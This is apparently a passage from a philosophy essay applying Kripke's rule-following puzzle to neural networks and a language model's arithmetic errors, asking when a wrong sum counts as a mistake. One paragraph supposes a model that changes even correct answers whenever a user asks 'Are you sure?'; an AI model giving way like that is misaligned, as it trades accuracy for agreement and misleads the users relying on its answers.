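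This result gives a precise form to Blackburn's reply to Kripke about repeating familiar steps. But no finite set of tests is enough if each step may depend on all the earlier ones, as it does when a chatbot writes out its reasoning. Mohsenvand proved that for any such set, there could be a network that passes every test and still goes wrong on a longer problem.

But the certificate compares the network with a table of correct digits that Mohsenvand chose. With a table for some other function, the same method could certify a network that computes that function perfectly. The guarantee for numbers of any length also assumes a computer that never breaks down or runs out of memory, so Kripke's question about malfunction still applies.

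The same problem arises for GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong sums. Calling them mistakes assumes that the model was supposed to add. As with the adder's stuck bit, an engineer might find the component that produced a wrong digit without learning which rule the model was supposed to follow. The developers' intentions and the model's training are good reasons to say that the rule was addition, but tracing the model's circuits would not reveal them. It also would not reveal whether the digits stand for numbers, which depends on what it takes for a model's states to refer to anything.

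We could learn more from how a model treats its own answers. A model might write 115 for 68 + 57, check the sum without any hint, find the missing carry and change the answer to 125. If it also left correct answers alone, its own behaviour, and not only its developers' plans, would give us a reason to call 115 a mistake. A model that gives way whenever a user asks "Are you sure?" would fail this test, because it would change correct answers too. The same test would distinguish a Smith who forgets to carry but sees the error on checking from a Smith who insists that 19 plus 19 is 28.

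Kripke's sceptic would reply that the model and Jones would both correct themselves in exactly the same way if they were checking their sums against a rule that differs from addition only for numbers too long for them ever to read.
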